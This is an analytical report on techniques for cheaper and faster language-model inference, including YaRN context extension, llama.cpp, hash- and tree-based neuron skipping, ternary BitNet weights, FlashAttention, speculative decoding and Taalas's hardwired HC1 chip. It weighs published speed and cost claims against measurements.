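Peng and colleagues report that YaRN needed 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. Their direct comparison supports the figure for steps. When they extended the context window of Llama 2 7B to 8,192 tokens, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps, while interpolation reached 3.34 after 1,000.

The tenfold saving in tokens is harder to confirm. To reach a context length of 32,768 tokens, Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps on 128 texts at a time, or 4.2 billion tokens in total. Peng and colleagues reached the same length in 400 steps on 64 texts at a time, or 0.84 billion tokens. By that count the saving is fivefold. Training took 128 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA's A100.

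Extended models also lost some ability. After YaRN lengthened its context window sixteenfold, with 400 steps of fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 35.7% to 30.0%. Guessing gives 25%. With interpolation, the score fell to 25.9%. Llama 2 7B lost less, dropping from 43.8% to 42.5%.

Researchers disagree about how well these models use their longer windows. Peng and colleagues hid a five-digit number in up to 128,000 tokens of meaningless filler, and their 7B model found it 99.4% of the time. But *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that models extended with minimal training, including with YaRN, fail even the simple "needle-in-a-haystack" test, which requires retrieving a fact from a long text. The two results are compatible if a number stands out more from filler than a fact does from ordinary prose.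 Either way, low perplexity and success at finding a hidden number are weak evidence that a model can work with a long document.

### Who uses this work now?

Model makers took up the context methods quickly. Peng and colleagues point to Alibaba's Qwen-7B and to Meta's Code Llama, which raised the base to a million, though Meta used its own name for the method and may have arrived at it independently. Forgather's *long context experiments*, the documentation of a small software project, gives Llama 3's base as 500,000. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2025) that most language models used rotary encoding and that extending it was a prominent way to achieve long context. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use YaRN to reach 131,072 tokens. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping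 Their Positional Embeddings* describes a rival method, in which a model is trained with position encoding that is then removed.

llama.cpp has become standard software for running models locally. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a page in the documentation for Alibaba's models, tells users how to quantize with it. The programmers who maintain it also added the context methods. cebtenzzre (2023), a contributor, was already working on bloc97's improved scaling when the YaRN paper came out, and renamed the pull request after the paper within a week.

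In February 2026, Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts models and maintains Transformers, the library that most model releases rely on, while llama.cpp runs on the calculation library ggml. The two teams said they wanted models in Transformers to work in llama.cpp with a single click. Willison observes that packaging for ordinary users had mostly been left to other programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio.

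Gerganov's work habits show roughly what one programmer could do by 2026. He wrote in June that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for coding, on an Apple desktop or a PC with an NVIDIA gaming card. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 15 GB. He described the model as very capable but gave it only "small mundane tasks". In March he had warned that the chain of software around local models was fragile and very probably still broken in subtle ways.

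### Better systems, or more people running them?

Both advances mainly widened access. Willison could run a model of GPT-3's class on his own hardware a few years sooner than he had expected, mostly because of Meta's work. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. Meta claimed that LLaMA 13B did better on most benchmarks with 26 GB, about a thirteenth of the size. llama.cpp then reduced LLaMA 13B to just under 8 GB, a little under a third of that.

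That threefold reduction made the model small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop, but it did little for companies with data centers, which could already use quantization. A laptop serves one person at a time, so it gains nothing from batching. Running a model at home can protect privacy and remove the need for an account, but it does not necessarily make each token cheaper to produce.

The best systems did not need the Reddit posts to handle long texts either. Anthropic was already offering a 100,000-token window in Claude in May 2023, a month before kaiokendev's post. YaRN also saved large laboratories little. Extending a model this way used less than 0.1% of the original training data, so a fivefold cut in that training hardly changes the total budget. For a group with eight GPUs, the same cut could decide whether the work was possible. A longer window also does not make a model cheaper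 to run, since the KV cache grows with the text.

The argument for a larger effect is that wider access brings in more contributors, and the laboratories then adopt their improvements. YaRN went from Reddit to an OpenAI model in about two years. But it is only one clear example, and it slightly reduced the compute needed for training without making inference faster.

All of this work depended on weights from a large company. Quantizing a model or changing its base takes a few lines of code, but only someone who has the weights can do it. Meta had offered LLaMA to researchers under strict terms that ruled out commercial use, and within days someone posted an unofficial BitTorrent link that let anyone download it. The leak certainly helped llama.cpp spread quickly. It was probably not essential, because Gerganov had already done the same kind of work on Whisper, a speech recognition model that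 OpenAI had released openly. By the end of March he had also added support for Cerebras-GPT, a language model under a permissive license. Willison knew of dozens of other open language models, but none had been small enough, good enough and open enough at once.

Outside programmers will probably continue to need released weights. *Giraffe (2023)*, another study of longer context, predicted that only a few large players would be able to afford to train competitive models. If so, outsiders can directly improve only the models that those companies release or fail to keep secret. For a closed model, they would have to publish their idea and leave the owner to decide whether to use it.

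## Could a different algorithm remove most of the work?

Quantization and longer context windows leave most of a network's calculation unchanged. Other researchers have tried to avoid that calculation. Some start from the observation that only a few of a large network's neurons matter much for any one input. A neuron is one row of weights in a layer and the single number it contributes to the layer's output. If a program could find the important neurons with little computation, it could skip the rest. Another proposal keeps all the neurons but limits their weights to −1, 0 and 1, so that the program can add and subtract instead of multiplying. In theory, these methods remove most of the work, but they have gained much less when compared with well-tuned GPU code.

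### Why skipping 99% of a layer does not make it 100 times faster

The feed-forward block in each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons. If it used only 143 of them for a token, it would do 1% of the operations, and an ideal machine would finish 100 times sooner. A real machine fetches weights from memory in fixed chunks. Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, put the usual chunk at 64 or 128 bytes. A 64-byte chunk holds 32 two-byte weights. Suppose a method needs a random 1% of the weights. The chance that a chunk contains at least one of them is

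$$1 - 0.99^{32} = 27.5\%$$

so the processor reads more than a quarter of the memory to use a hundredth of it. When reading is the bottleneck, the layer runs at most 3.6 times as fast.

Storing each neuron's weights side by side solves this problem for one user but not for a batch. If 128 users each need a different random 1% of the neurons, the chip has to read 72% of the full set. Picking out single neurons also wastes a GPU's arithmetic units, which work fastest on large, solid blocks of numbers.

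The rest of the network sets another limit. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer design, gives the overall speed-up when a part that took a fraction $f$ of the time becomes $s$ times faster:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

The feed-forward blocks hold about 70% of Llama 3 8B's weights. If they also take 70% of the running time, making them five times faster would make the whole model 2.3 times faster, and making them 100 times faster would make it only 3.3 times faster.

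### Finding neurons with hash tables

SLIDE, the Rice University method that treats training as a search problem, looks for the neurons that will respond most strongly to an input. A neuron responds strongly when its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input, so the program needs a quick way to find similar lists of numbers. Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, used locality-sensitive hashing, which turns a list into a short code in such a way that similar lists tend to get the same code. The method has four steps:

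1. Before training, it computes a code for every neuron's weights and files the neuron in a table under that code.
2. When an input arrives, it computes the input's code and looks up the neurons filed there.
3. It calculates the outputs of those neurons only and treats all the others as zero.
4. It corrects only the weights it used, and from time to time it refiles neurons whose weights have changed.

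One table would miss too many neurons, so SLIDE keeps $L$ tables and combines $K$ hash functions into the code for each. If a neuron and an input agree on a single hash function with probability $p$, at least one table matches them with probability

$$1-(1-p^K)^L$$

One of the experiments used $K=9$ and $L=50$. With these values, a neuron with $p=0.8$ is in a matching bucket 99.9% of the time, and one with $p=0.5$ only 9% of the time. To save time, the program stops looking once it has enough neurons.

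Unlike language models, the test networks had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and a huge output layer, with 670,091 neurons for a dataset of Amazon products. The output layer accounted for more than 99% of the calculation, and SLIDE used fewer than 0.5% of that layer's neurons for each input. On a 44-core CPU, SLIDE trained the network to the same accuracy 3.5 times as fast as Google's TensorFlow software did on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, and over 10 times as fast as TensorFlow did on the same CPU.

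In *Deep Learning Breakthrough*, Shrivastava estimates that SLIDE reduces the number of operations about 200-fold. Most of that reduction therefore did not translate into speed, even against ordinary software on the same processor. The data also favored SLIDE in the comparison with the V100. The inputs were almost entirely zeros, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a GPU's advantage is not always noticeable on such data. On the smaller of their two datasets, SLIDE without the final tuning was only 1.8 times as fast as the GPU.

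In a follow-up, Daghaghi and colleagues showed how much the algorithm's speed depended on memory. They stored neighboring neurons together, used the CPU's instructions for handling many numbers at once, and lowered the numerical precision. The same algorithm then ran two to seven times as fast on the same hardware.

Researchers have since found other uses for hashing, but it has not replaced matrix multiplication in language models. *Sketch-GNN* (2024) lists later work that applied hashing to attention or trained the hash functions. *TENNOR* (2026) uses one of SLIDE's families of hash functions in a system for running networks securely. SLIDE originally targeted the output layer, which is a small part of a modern language model. In Llama 3 8B, that layer has about 524 million weights, under 7% of the total, so removing it would speed up a single user's answer by about 7%.

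### Choosing neurons with a decision tree

Peter Belcak and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zürich replaced the hash tables with a decision tree that the layer learns during training, along with its other weights. In their language model, UltraFastBERT, each feed-forward layer arranges 4,095 neurons in a tree with 12 levels. For each token, the program calculates the top neuron's number. If the number is positive, the program moves down to the neuron on the right, and otherwise to the one on the left. It repeats this to the bottom of the tree and adds up the contributions of the 12 neurons it visited. Doubling the layer's size adds one more step.

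The earlier *Fast Feedforward Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) claimed that such layers could be up to 220 times as fast as ordinary ones and six times as fast as mixture-of-experts layers, which route tokens to large blocks of neurons. The speedups were much smaller in the trained networks for which the paper gave both speed and accuracy. In an image classifier, the most extreme version used 8 neurons, seven of them only to make decisions, in place of 128. This 16-fold cut made the layer only 3.93 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 79.8%. The sixfold advantage over mixture of experts came from a timing test in which the mixture-of-experts layer picked a single expert, and the paper acknowledges that such a layer cannot be trained in that setting.

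In *Exponentially Faster Language Modeling*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023) calculated a possible speed-up of 341 times for UltraFastBERT, because each token uses only 12 of a layer's 4,095 neurons. Against the fastest ordinary code, they measured speed-ups of 78 times on a laptop CPU and 3.15 times on a GPU. These figures cover the feed-forward layer alone. Belcak and Wattenhofer attribute the gap to the long effort put into ordinary matrix multiplication, for which chip makers supply excellent and often secret code. No such code existed for their method. The test also processed 16,384 tokens at once, which together needed most of the layer's neurons.

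UltraFastBERT nearly matched similar models on most tests in a language benchmark. But on CoLA, which measures how well a model recognizes grammatical sentences, it scored 35.1, while two ordinary models trained with the same recipe scored 45.0 and 47.9. BERT models classify text rather than generate it, so the results left open whether the method would work in a chatbot.

Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues studied this question in *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026). For their main experiments, they trained text-generating models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They also timed single layers on an NVIDIA A100.

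| Layer | Operations, relative to the ordinary layer | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 3.03 ms | 1.0 |
| Tree of depth 4 | 26.7% | 1.08 ms | 2.8 |
| Tree of depth 6 | 9.5% | 0.35 ms | 8.7 |
| Tree of depth 13 | 0.16% | 0.57 ms | 5.3 |

At depth 6, the speed-up nearly matches the cut in operations, a much better result than the 2023 GPU test. At depth 13, the layer does a sixtieth as many operations as at depth 6 but takes longer, because each decision can start only after the one above it finishes, and a deeper tree has more of these steps. Sedghi and colleagues describe their speed results as theoretical and simulated potential, not as something operators could use immediately.

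The gain for a whole model would be smaller. The depth-6 design leaves attention unchanged, so it avoids 58% of the model's calculation, for a speed-up of at most about 2.4 times. It also makes the model less accurate, raising perplexity from 15.83 to 17.57 on one collection of text and from 17.2 to 20.01 on another. At depth 4 the increase was about 5%. Some of the other tests can't show whether the tree preserved accuracy. On MMLU, all the models scored between 24.9% and 26.7%, which is about what guessing gives.

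### Replacing multiplication with addition

BitNet b1.58, from researchers at Microsoft and Chinese universities, stores every weight as −1, 0 or 1. These are called ternary weights, and "1.58" is $\log_2 3$, the number of bits needed to choose among three equally likely values. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) gives the rounding rule, which divides each weight by the average absolute value of the weights in its matrix, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below −1 to −1. For the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −0.7, the average absolute value is 0.46, and they become 1, 0, 0 and −1. To apply them to four inputs, the chip adds the first, subtracts the fourth, skips the other two, and multiplies the total by 0.46 once.

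The model learns with this rounding in place. Rounding hides which way each weight should be adjusted, so the software keeps a more precise copy of each weight and adjusts it as if the rounding had not happened. Training therefore needs no fewer computing resources, and only the finished model is small.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* that BitNet b1.58 matched 16-bit models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) gives the reported gains over a 16-bit baseline as up to 2.71 times the speed and 8.9 times the total output. But many people already ran models at about 4.5 bits per weight, and going from 4.5 to 1.6 bits cuts the bytes needed for the weights by less than a factor of three.

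Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more serious test in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, training a model with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. Excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, its weights took up 0.4 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for Qwen. On a laptop CPU it took 29 milliseconds per token to Qwen's 65, so using 6.5 times less memory for weights made it 2.2 times as fast. A 4-bit Qwen took up 0.7 GB and scored about three points lower than BitNet on average, but the report doesn't give its speed, which is the comparison a laptop owner would most want. The claimed twelvefold energy saving covers only arithmetic, not memory, where most of the energy goes.

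By September 2026, ternary models had become much larger. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 of them, including one with 27 billion weights and a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 that others had converted after training. Up to 51.5% of the weights were zeros, so they designed a more compact format in which one bit marks whether a weight is zero and only non-zero weights need another bit for the sign. Their code generated tokens up to 1.27 times as fast as existing ternary software on GPUs and up to 1.18 times as fast on CPUs. The study covers storage and speed, so it does not settle whether the largest ternary models answer as well as their originals.

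This code unpacks each weight into an ordinary 8-bit or 16-bit number and still multiplies it with the chip's usual circuits, so the gain comes from reading fewer bytes. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* (2026) also concludes that on CPUs, GPUs and Google's chips, this conversion cancels the computing benefit, and only new hardware could recover it. In practice, ternary weights are therefore a very strong form of quantization.

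Low-bit weights also don't shrink the KV cache. Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024), in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs*, applied Amdahl's law to models with such weights because the weights speed up only part of the calculation. The unchanged cache has a large effect on busy servers. The table shows how much data a chip must read per step for a model the size of Llama 3 8B, with 1.6 bits per ternary weight and a 16-bit cache.

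| Use | 16-bit weights | Ternary weights | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 4,000 tokens | 16.5 GB | 2.1 GB | 7.7 times |
| One user, 128,000 tokens | 33.2 GB | 18.8 GB | 1.8 times |
| 128 users, 4,000 tokens each | 84.7 GB | 70.3 GB | 1.2 times |

A server could use the freed memory to serve more users, but for a model of this size the main beneficiary is a single person with a short text.

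The MatMul-free language model of 2024 goes further and removes attention as well. As *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025), a successor, explains, the model keeps one running list of numbers, $h$, as its memory of the text. For each token, ternary weights produce a list of candidate values $c$ and a list $f$ of how much to keep, and the model updates its memory:

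$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\odot c_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. For lists of 4,096 numbers, that takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with about 17 million for a full matrix. The model's memory has a fixed size, so it needs no KV cache that grows with the text, but it may lose details that attention could have looked up. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024) reports results on par with standard models, but it includes no test at 100 billion weights or more, for lack of computing power. It ends with a call for institutions that could afford such a test to invest in the approach.

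### Borrowed ideas that became standard

FlashAttention does not reduce the number of scores that attention has to calculate. In a text of 8,192 tokens, comparing every token with every other gives 67 million scores for each of a layer's attention heads, or 134 MB at two bytes each. Earlier software wrote this table to the GPU's main memory, read it back to turn the scores into proportions, wrote it out again and read it once more. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford showed in 2022 how to avoid this. Their program brings in a small tile of keys and values at a time, computes its scores in the fast memory on the processor, and keeps three running results for each token: the largest score so far ($m$), a sum ($\ell$) and a weighted total of the values ($o$). A new tile with scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$ changes them as follows:

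$$m' = \max(m, \max_i s_i), \quad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_i e^{s_i-m'}, \quad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_i e^{s_i-m'}v_i$$

After the last tile, $o/\ell$ is the same answer as before, apart from rounding. Programmers of scientific software had used tiles for decades, and the method of counting memory transfers came from 1980s work on sorting data too large for a computer's memory. Dao's group reported training GPT-2 three times as fast as a common implementation did, but training BERT only 15% faster than a well-tuned, record-setting implementation did.

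Speculative decoding makes the chip do more arithmetic. Processors have long guessed which way a program will branch, run ahead, and discarded the work if the guess was wrong. Two groups, at Google and DeepMind, applied a similar idea to language models in 2022 and 2023. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's weights once instead of once per token. If the small model gave a token probability $q$ and the large one gives it $p$, the program keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token by a rule that exactly corrects the bias, so the text has the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

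If the program accepts each drafted token with probability $\alpha$ and drafts $k$ of them, one pass yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k=4$, that is 3.4. The large model has processed five positions to get them, about 50% more arithmetic than usual. If drafting four tokens takes a fifth as long as one pass of the large model, the output is still 2.8 times as fast, because those arithmetic units would otherwise have been idle. The gain shrinks in large batches, where they are busy.

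Like SLIDE and the tree, mixture-of-experts models skip work, but in larger pieces. A small router scores each expert (a complete feed-forward block) for the current token. The model runs the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. The idea dates from 1991, and Hinton was one of its inventors. Each expert uses ordinary dense matrices, so the usual fast code works, and a server can process all the tokens bound for the same expert together.

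### Why some methods spread and others did not

A tree finds its block of neurons in far fewer steps than a router that scores every expert, but this saves little because scoring is a small part of the work. Scoring eight experts for a list of 4,096 numbers takes about 33,000 multiplications, while running one expert takes over a hundred million. The tree has not shown better accuracy either. In models with 125 million weights, Sedghi and colleagues found only negligible differences between trees and mixtures of experts that skipped the same share of the work. With accuracy about equal, mixtures of experts have the advantage because they suit existing chips and laboratories already have the software for them.

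Another advantage of FlashAttention and speculative decoding is that they leave a model's answers unchanged, so an operator can apply them to a finished model, time it, and decide the same week whether to use them. Tree layers and ternary weights can make a model worse, and finding out how much worse requires training a large one. Sedghi and colleagues put tree layers into an already trained model and trained it on about 26 billion more tokens, but its perplexity still ended up 2% to 8% above the original's. Converting trained models to ternary weights has often worked poorly too. In the 2025 BitNet tests, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that others had converted averaged 49.8, compared with 60.7 for the 2-billion-weight BitNet, which was trained with ternary weights from the start.

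The need to retrain does not rule out an algorithm, though, because mixture-of-experts models need it too. Laboratories regularly train new models from scratch and will change the design if they expect a large enough benefit. Retraining is a bigger obstacle for outsiders, who can rarely pay for the training run that would prove their case. Some methods skip neurons without retraining. Deja Vu (2023), which Sedghi and colleagues cite, predicts which neurons and attention heads of a finished model are important. Shrivastava and Dao are both coauthors, which shows how quickly an idea from outside can reach people who know the chips well.

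Ternary weights have the best prospects of the three proposals because they already reduce memory traffic on ordinary chips, and ternary models have grown from 2 billion weights to over 200 billion. Tree layers depend more on better code, which a programmer or an AI system that searches for faster programs might write. But if attention stays the same, that code is unlikely to make a whole model more than two or three times as fast. A much larger gain from any of these methods would probably require changing attention too, or a chip designed for the new calculation.

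## Could a specialized digital chip run models many times faster?

A chip that performs only one calculation can leave out the parts that a general-purpose chip needs for other calculations. Taalas's HC1, unveiled in February 2026, is an extreme example. It runs one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and can never run an unrelated one. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, dozens of times as many as a GPU. That figure is plausible, though the company measured it itself. How much the chip lowers the cost per token is much less certain and depends heavily on how long people keep using the same model.

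### Weights in the wiring

A factory builds a chip in layers, printing each one through a patterned stencil called a mask. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper ones form the metal wires that connect them. In mask ROM (read-only memory), the wire pattern determines the stored numbers. Game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s used ROM, and *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposed storing language models the same way, with one chip per model.

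The HC1 stores its weights in mask ROM. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's 100-plus layers change from one model to the next, so Taalas can reuse the rest of the design.

The chip also has to multiply by each weight, and ordinary circuits for this would take up far too much space. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) gives a figure of more than 200 transistors for a circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit number. Eight billion of these circuits, one for each weight, would need more than 1.6 trillion transistors, but the HC1 has only 53 billion. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas chief executive Ljubisa Bajic says his chip can store four bits and do the multiplication with a single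 transistor.

Taalas keeps the circuit secret, but the claim is not absurd. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so an incoming number has only 16 possible products. A chip could calculate those once and let the wiring at each weight pick the right one. The *Hardwired-Neurons* design uses a related shortcut. In OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, a neuron can take in 2,880 numbers, and the proposed chip would handle them as follows:

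1. The wires bring together all the inputs that share a weight value.
2. Counting circuits add up each of the 16 groups.
3. Sixteen multipliers multiply each total by its weight value.
4. An adder combines the results.

This replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the proposed design is predicted to be a thousand times as energy-efficient as GPUs. That prediction is much weaker evidence than a working chip would be.

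The HC1 never has to fetch its weights from memory, because each one is wired in where the multiplication happens. Memory bandwidth therefore doesn't limit how fast it can read them. The HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second, or one every 59 microseconds. An ordinary chip using 16-bit weights would have to read 272 terabytes a second to match that speed, which is 57 times the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H200.

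### What can still change

The HC1 also has some SRAM, the fast rewritable memory found on most processors. It holds the KV cache and any adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds. For an input $x$ and a fixed matrix $W$, an adapter changes the output to

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. One of Llama's large matrices has 59 million weights. An adapter that squeezes the input down to 16 numbers and expands it again needs only 295,000, or 0.5% as many. Adapters can change a model's style or teach it a narrow task, but they cannot turn it into a much better model.

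XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* describes another kind of flexibility. The ROM may store each weight as a position in a table of values, and the chip can load a new table when it starts. Loading a new table would change every weight that shares an entry by the same amount, so it could help with a revised version of the same model but could not reproduce an arbitrary new set of weights.

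The cache is a tighter constraint. *Physical Foundation Models* points out that fixing the weights does not reduce the data that attention has to move. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit. Even if every transistor that did not hold a weight went into SRAM, the HC1 would have about 0.9 GB, enough for a 16-bit cache of about 7,000 tokens. The real limit must be lower because the chip needs other circuits too, although storing the cache in fewer bits would raise it. The 17.2 GB cache for a text of 128,000 tokens would be far too large.

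### Who measured the speed?

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic gives the source of each figure in Taalas's comparison. The numbers below come from Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck*, except the H200 figure, which is calculated from Taalas's claim that its chip is 74 times as fast as the H200. All are for Llama 3.1 8B with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

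| Chip | Tokens a second for one user | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | about 230 | NVIDIA baseline, cited by Taalas |
| NVIDIA B200, its successor | 353 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,981 | Artificial Analysis, a testing firm |
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas |

Taalas measured its own chip, the HC1, while an outside firm measured the strongest competitor. Outside support for the HC1 figure is limited. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, tried Taalas's public chatbot and found it so fast that a video of it "would look more like a screenshot". This supports the claim of very high speed but does not confirm the exact number, and users of the chatbot cannot check the chip's power use or cost. In August 2026, Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* still described the speed and power figures as company-supplied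 and awaiting independent validation.

Part of the gain comes from lower precision. The HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which Bajic acknowledges makes the answers somewhat worse. Kurt's tests of the same model showed that 3-bit weights can make it noticeably worse at math, but Taalas uses its own format, so its loss could be smaller or larger. An H200 also runs faster with smaller weights, and at 4 bits it could generate at most 1,200 tokens a second for one user. The HC1 is 14 times as fast as that limit, which is still a large gain but much smaller than 74 times.

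The model is also old and small. Willison notes it dates from July 2024. Bajic says it is "clearly not on the leading edge" and that Taalas chose it because it was small and openly available.

### One fast answer or many cheap ones?

The price of a token depends largely on a chip's total output, and batching raises a GPU's total output. For texts of the length Taalas tested, an H200 serving 256 users has to read 16 GB of weights and about 50 GB of caches to generate one token for each user. That takes 13.8 milliseconds, so the H200 can generate at most about 18,500 tokens a second across all users. Its actual output would be lower because it also has to process the users' prompts.

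Taalas publishes the HC1's speed per user but not its total output. The chip could process several users' tokens at once in different layers, but by the estimate above, its SRAM could hold 16-bit caches for at most three users with 2,000-token texts. Its total output is therefore probably between one and several times 17,000 tokens per second. The HC1 is 74 times as fast for one user, but it may produce about as many tokens in total as a busy H200.

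The HC1 has a clearer advantage in power and manufacturing cost. Its card uses about 200 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H200, and it needs no stacked memory or liquid cooling. Bajic claims that the hardware uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. The power claim is plausible if GPUs in practice run well below their theoretical maximum speed. Outsiders cannot check the cost claim because Taalas has not published a price.

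Taalas estimates that a million tokens cost 0.75 cents on its HC1 chip. Financial Express compares this with 20 to 49 cents on GPUs, which would make the HC1 at least 27 times cheaper. AI Central gives about two cents for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on comparable models, which would make it less than three times cheaper. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares it with the 10 cents that Cerebras charged in February 2026, but a customer's price includes profit and idle time, so it is a poor match for Taalas's estimate of its own costs. The Blackwell comparison is the most useful for a forecast because large operators can already buy those chips.

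Speed for one user is still useful in itself, especially for programs that call a model many times in sequence. But as Techzine points out, such programs also wait for web pages and other software. If a task takes 60 seconds of writing and 10 seconds of waiting, making the writing 74 times as fast cuts the total from 70 seconds to just under 11, so the task runs only about 6.5 times as fast.

### How much silicon would a trillion weights need?

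The HC1 fits 8 billion weights on 815 square millimeters, close to the largest chip that current factory equipment can print. At the same density, a trillion weights would need 125 of these chips, with a total area of about a tenth of a square meter. But at 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB, which would fit in the memory of four H200s.

The silicon alone would not be expensive. A standard wafer, the disc that a factory cuts into chips, yields about 60 chips of this size, so 125 chips would take a little over two wafers if none were defective. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* puts the price of a wafer at $3,000 to $5,000 for older manufacturing processes and more than $15,000 for the most advanced. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, the silicon would cost about $21,000, or $42,000 if half the chips failed.

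Each of the 125 chips would hold different weights, however, so each would need its own masks. *Hardwired-Neurons* estimates that hardwiring a 120-billion-weight model conventionally would take over 200 complete mask sets and cost $6 billion, or about $30 million a set. If Taalas replaces only two mask layers in a hundred, the masks for a new chip design might cost $600,000, and those for the full trillion-weight model about $75 million. This estimate is rough because some masks cost much more than others, but it fits a remark by Paresh Kharya, Taalas's head of products, who told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customized chips for it.

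The planned second-generation chip, the HC2, would hold about 20 billion weights, reducing the number of chips needed to 50. Kharya said that even models with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips, but his own figures imply they would need more.

Connecting the chips is a harder problem. Taalas simulated running DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, and got about 12,000 tokens a second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens, according to The Kaitchup. The Next Platform guesses that this would take around 35 cards. R1 has 61 layers, so the simulated speed allows 1.4 microseconds per layer, including the time to pass results between cards. The HC1 takes 1.8 microseconds per layer on a much smaller model, with no transfers. The HC2 would therefore have to be considerably faster than the HC1, as well as denser.

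R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. A GPU skips the arithmetic for the others, but a hardwired chip needs silicon for every weight, and most of its multiplying circuits would be idle at any moment unless the chip served many users at once.

### What happened to the second chip?

In February 2026, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 hardware in the spring and a leading-edge model on the HC2 by winter. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas in August and completed the purchase in November. There was still no public measurement of an HC2 by then. The Russian article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) describes the HC1 as the company's first chip. It reports that the price could reach $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional, and that AMD has not said which products will use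 the technology or when they will go on sale.

The missing second model matters because Taalas's business depends on its claim that it can turn new weights into working cards in two months. The HC1 appeared 19 months after Meta released the model it runs. Much of that time must have gone into designing the base chip, so the delay doesn't disprove the claim, but only a second model delivered on schedule would confirm it.

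The company built its first product with 24 people and about $30 million, so the $2.9 billion price suggests that AMD saw something valuable in it, though perhaps not the HC1 itself. Futurum thinks that AMD mainly wanted the quick design process and the engineers, and does not assume that the chip will continue in its current form. AMD (2026) says only that it plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. XPU.pub suggests that GPUs could process the prompts while hardwired chips generate the answers.

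### Less extreme designs

Cerebras keeps the weights changeable but stores them on the processor. Its chip is the size of a whole wafer and has 44 GB of SRAM, enough for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. Cerebras claims an on-chip bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, which would allow the chip to read all the weights in less than a microsecond. But the chip takes about 500 microseconds per token, so it must spend most of that time on other things, such as moving partial results across the wafer and waiting for one step to finish before starting the next. This suggests that Taalas's lead over Cerebras comes largely from simpler, fixed data paths.

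Unlike Taalas, Cerebras has a customer running a leading model on its hardware. Techzine reports that OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware to selected customers at 750 tokens a second, up to ten times as fast as other versions. SemiAnalysis describes OpenAI as willing to pay tens of billions of dollars for Cerebras computing. The speed is expensive because a trillion-weight model would fill 12 Cerebras wafers, even at 4 bits per weight.

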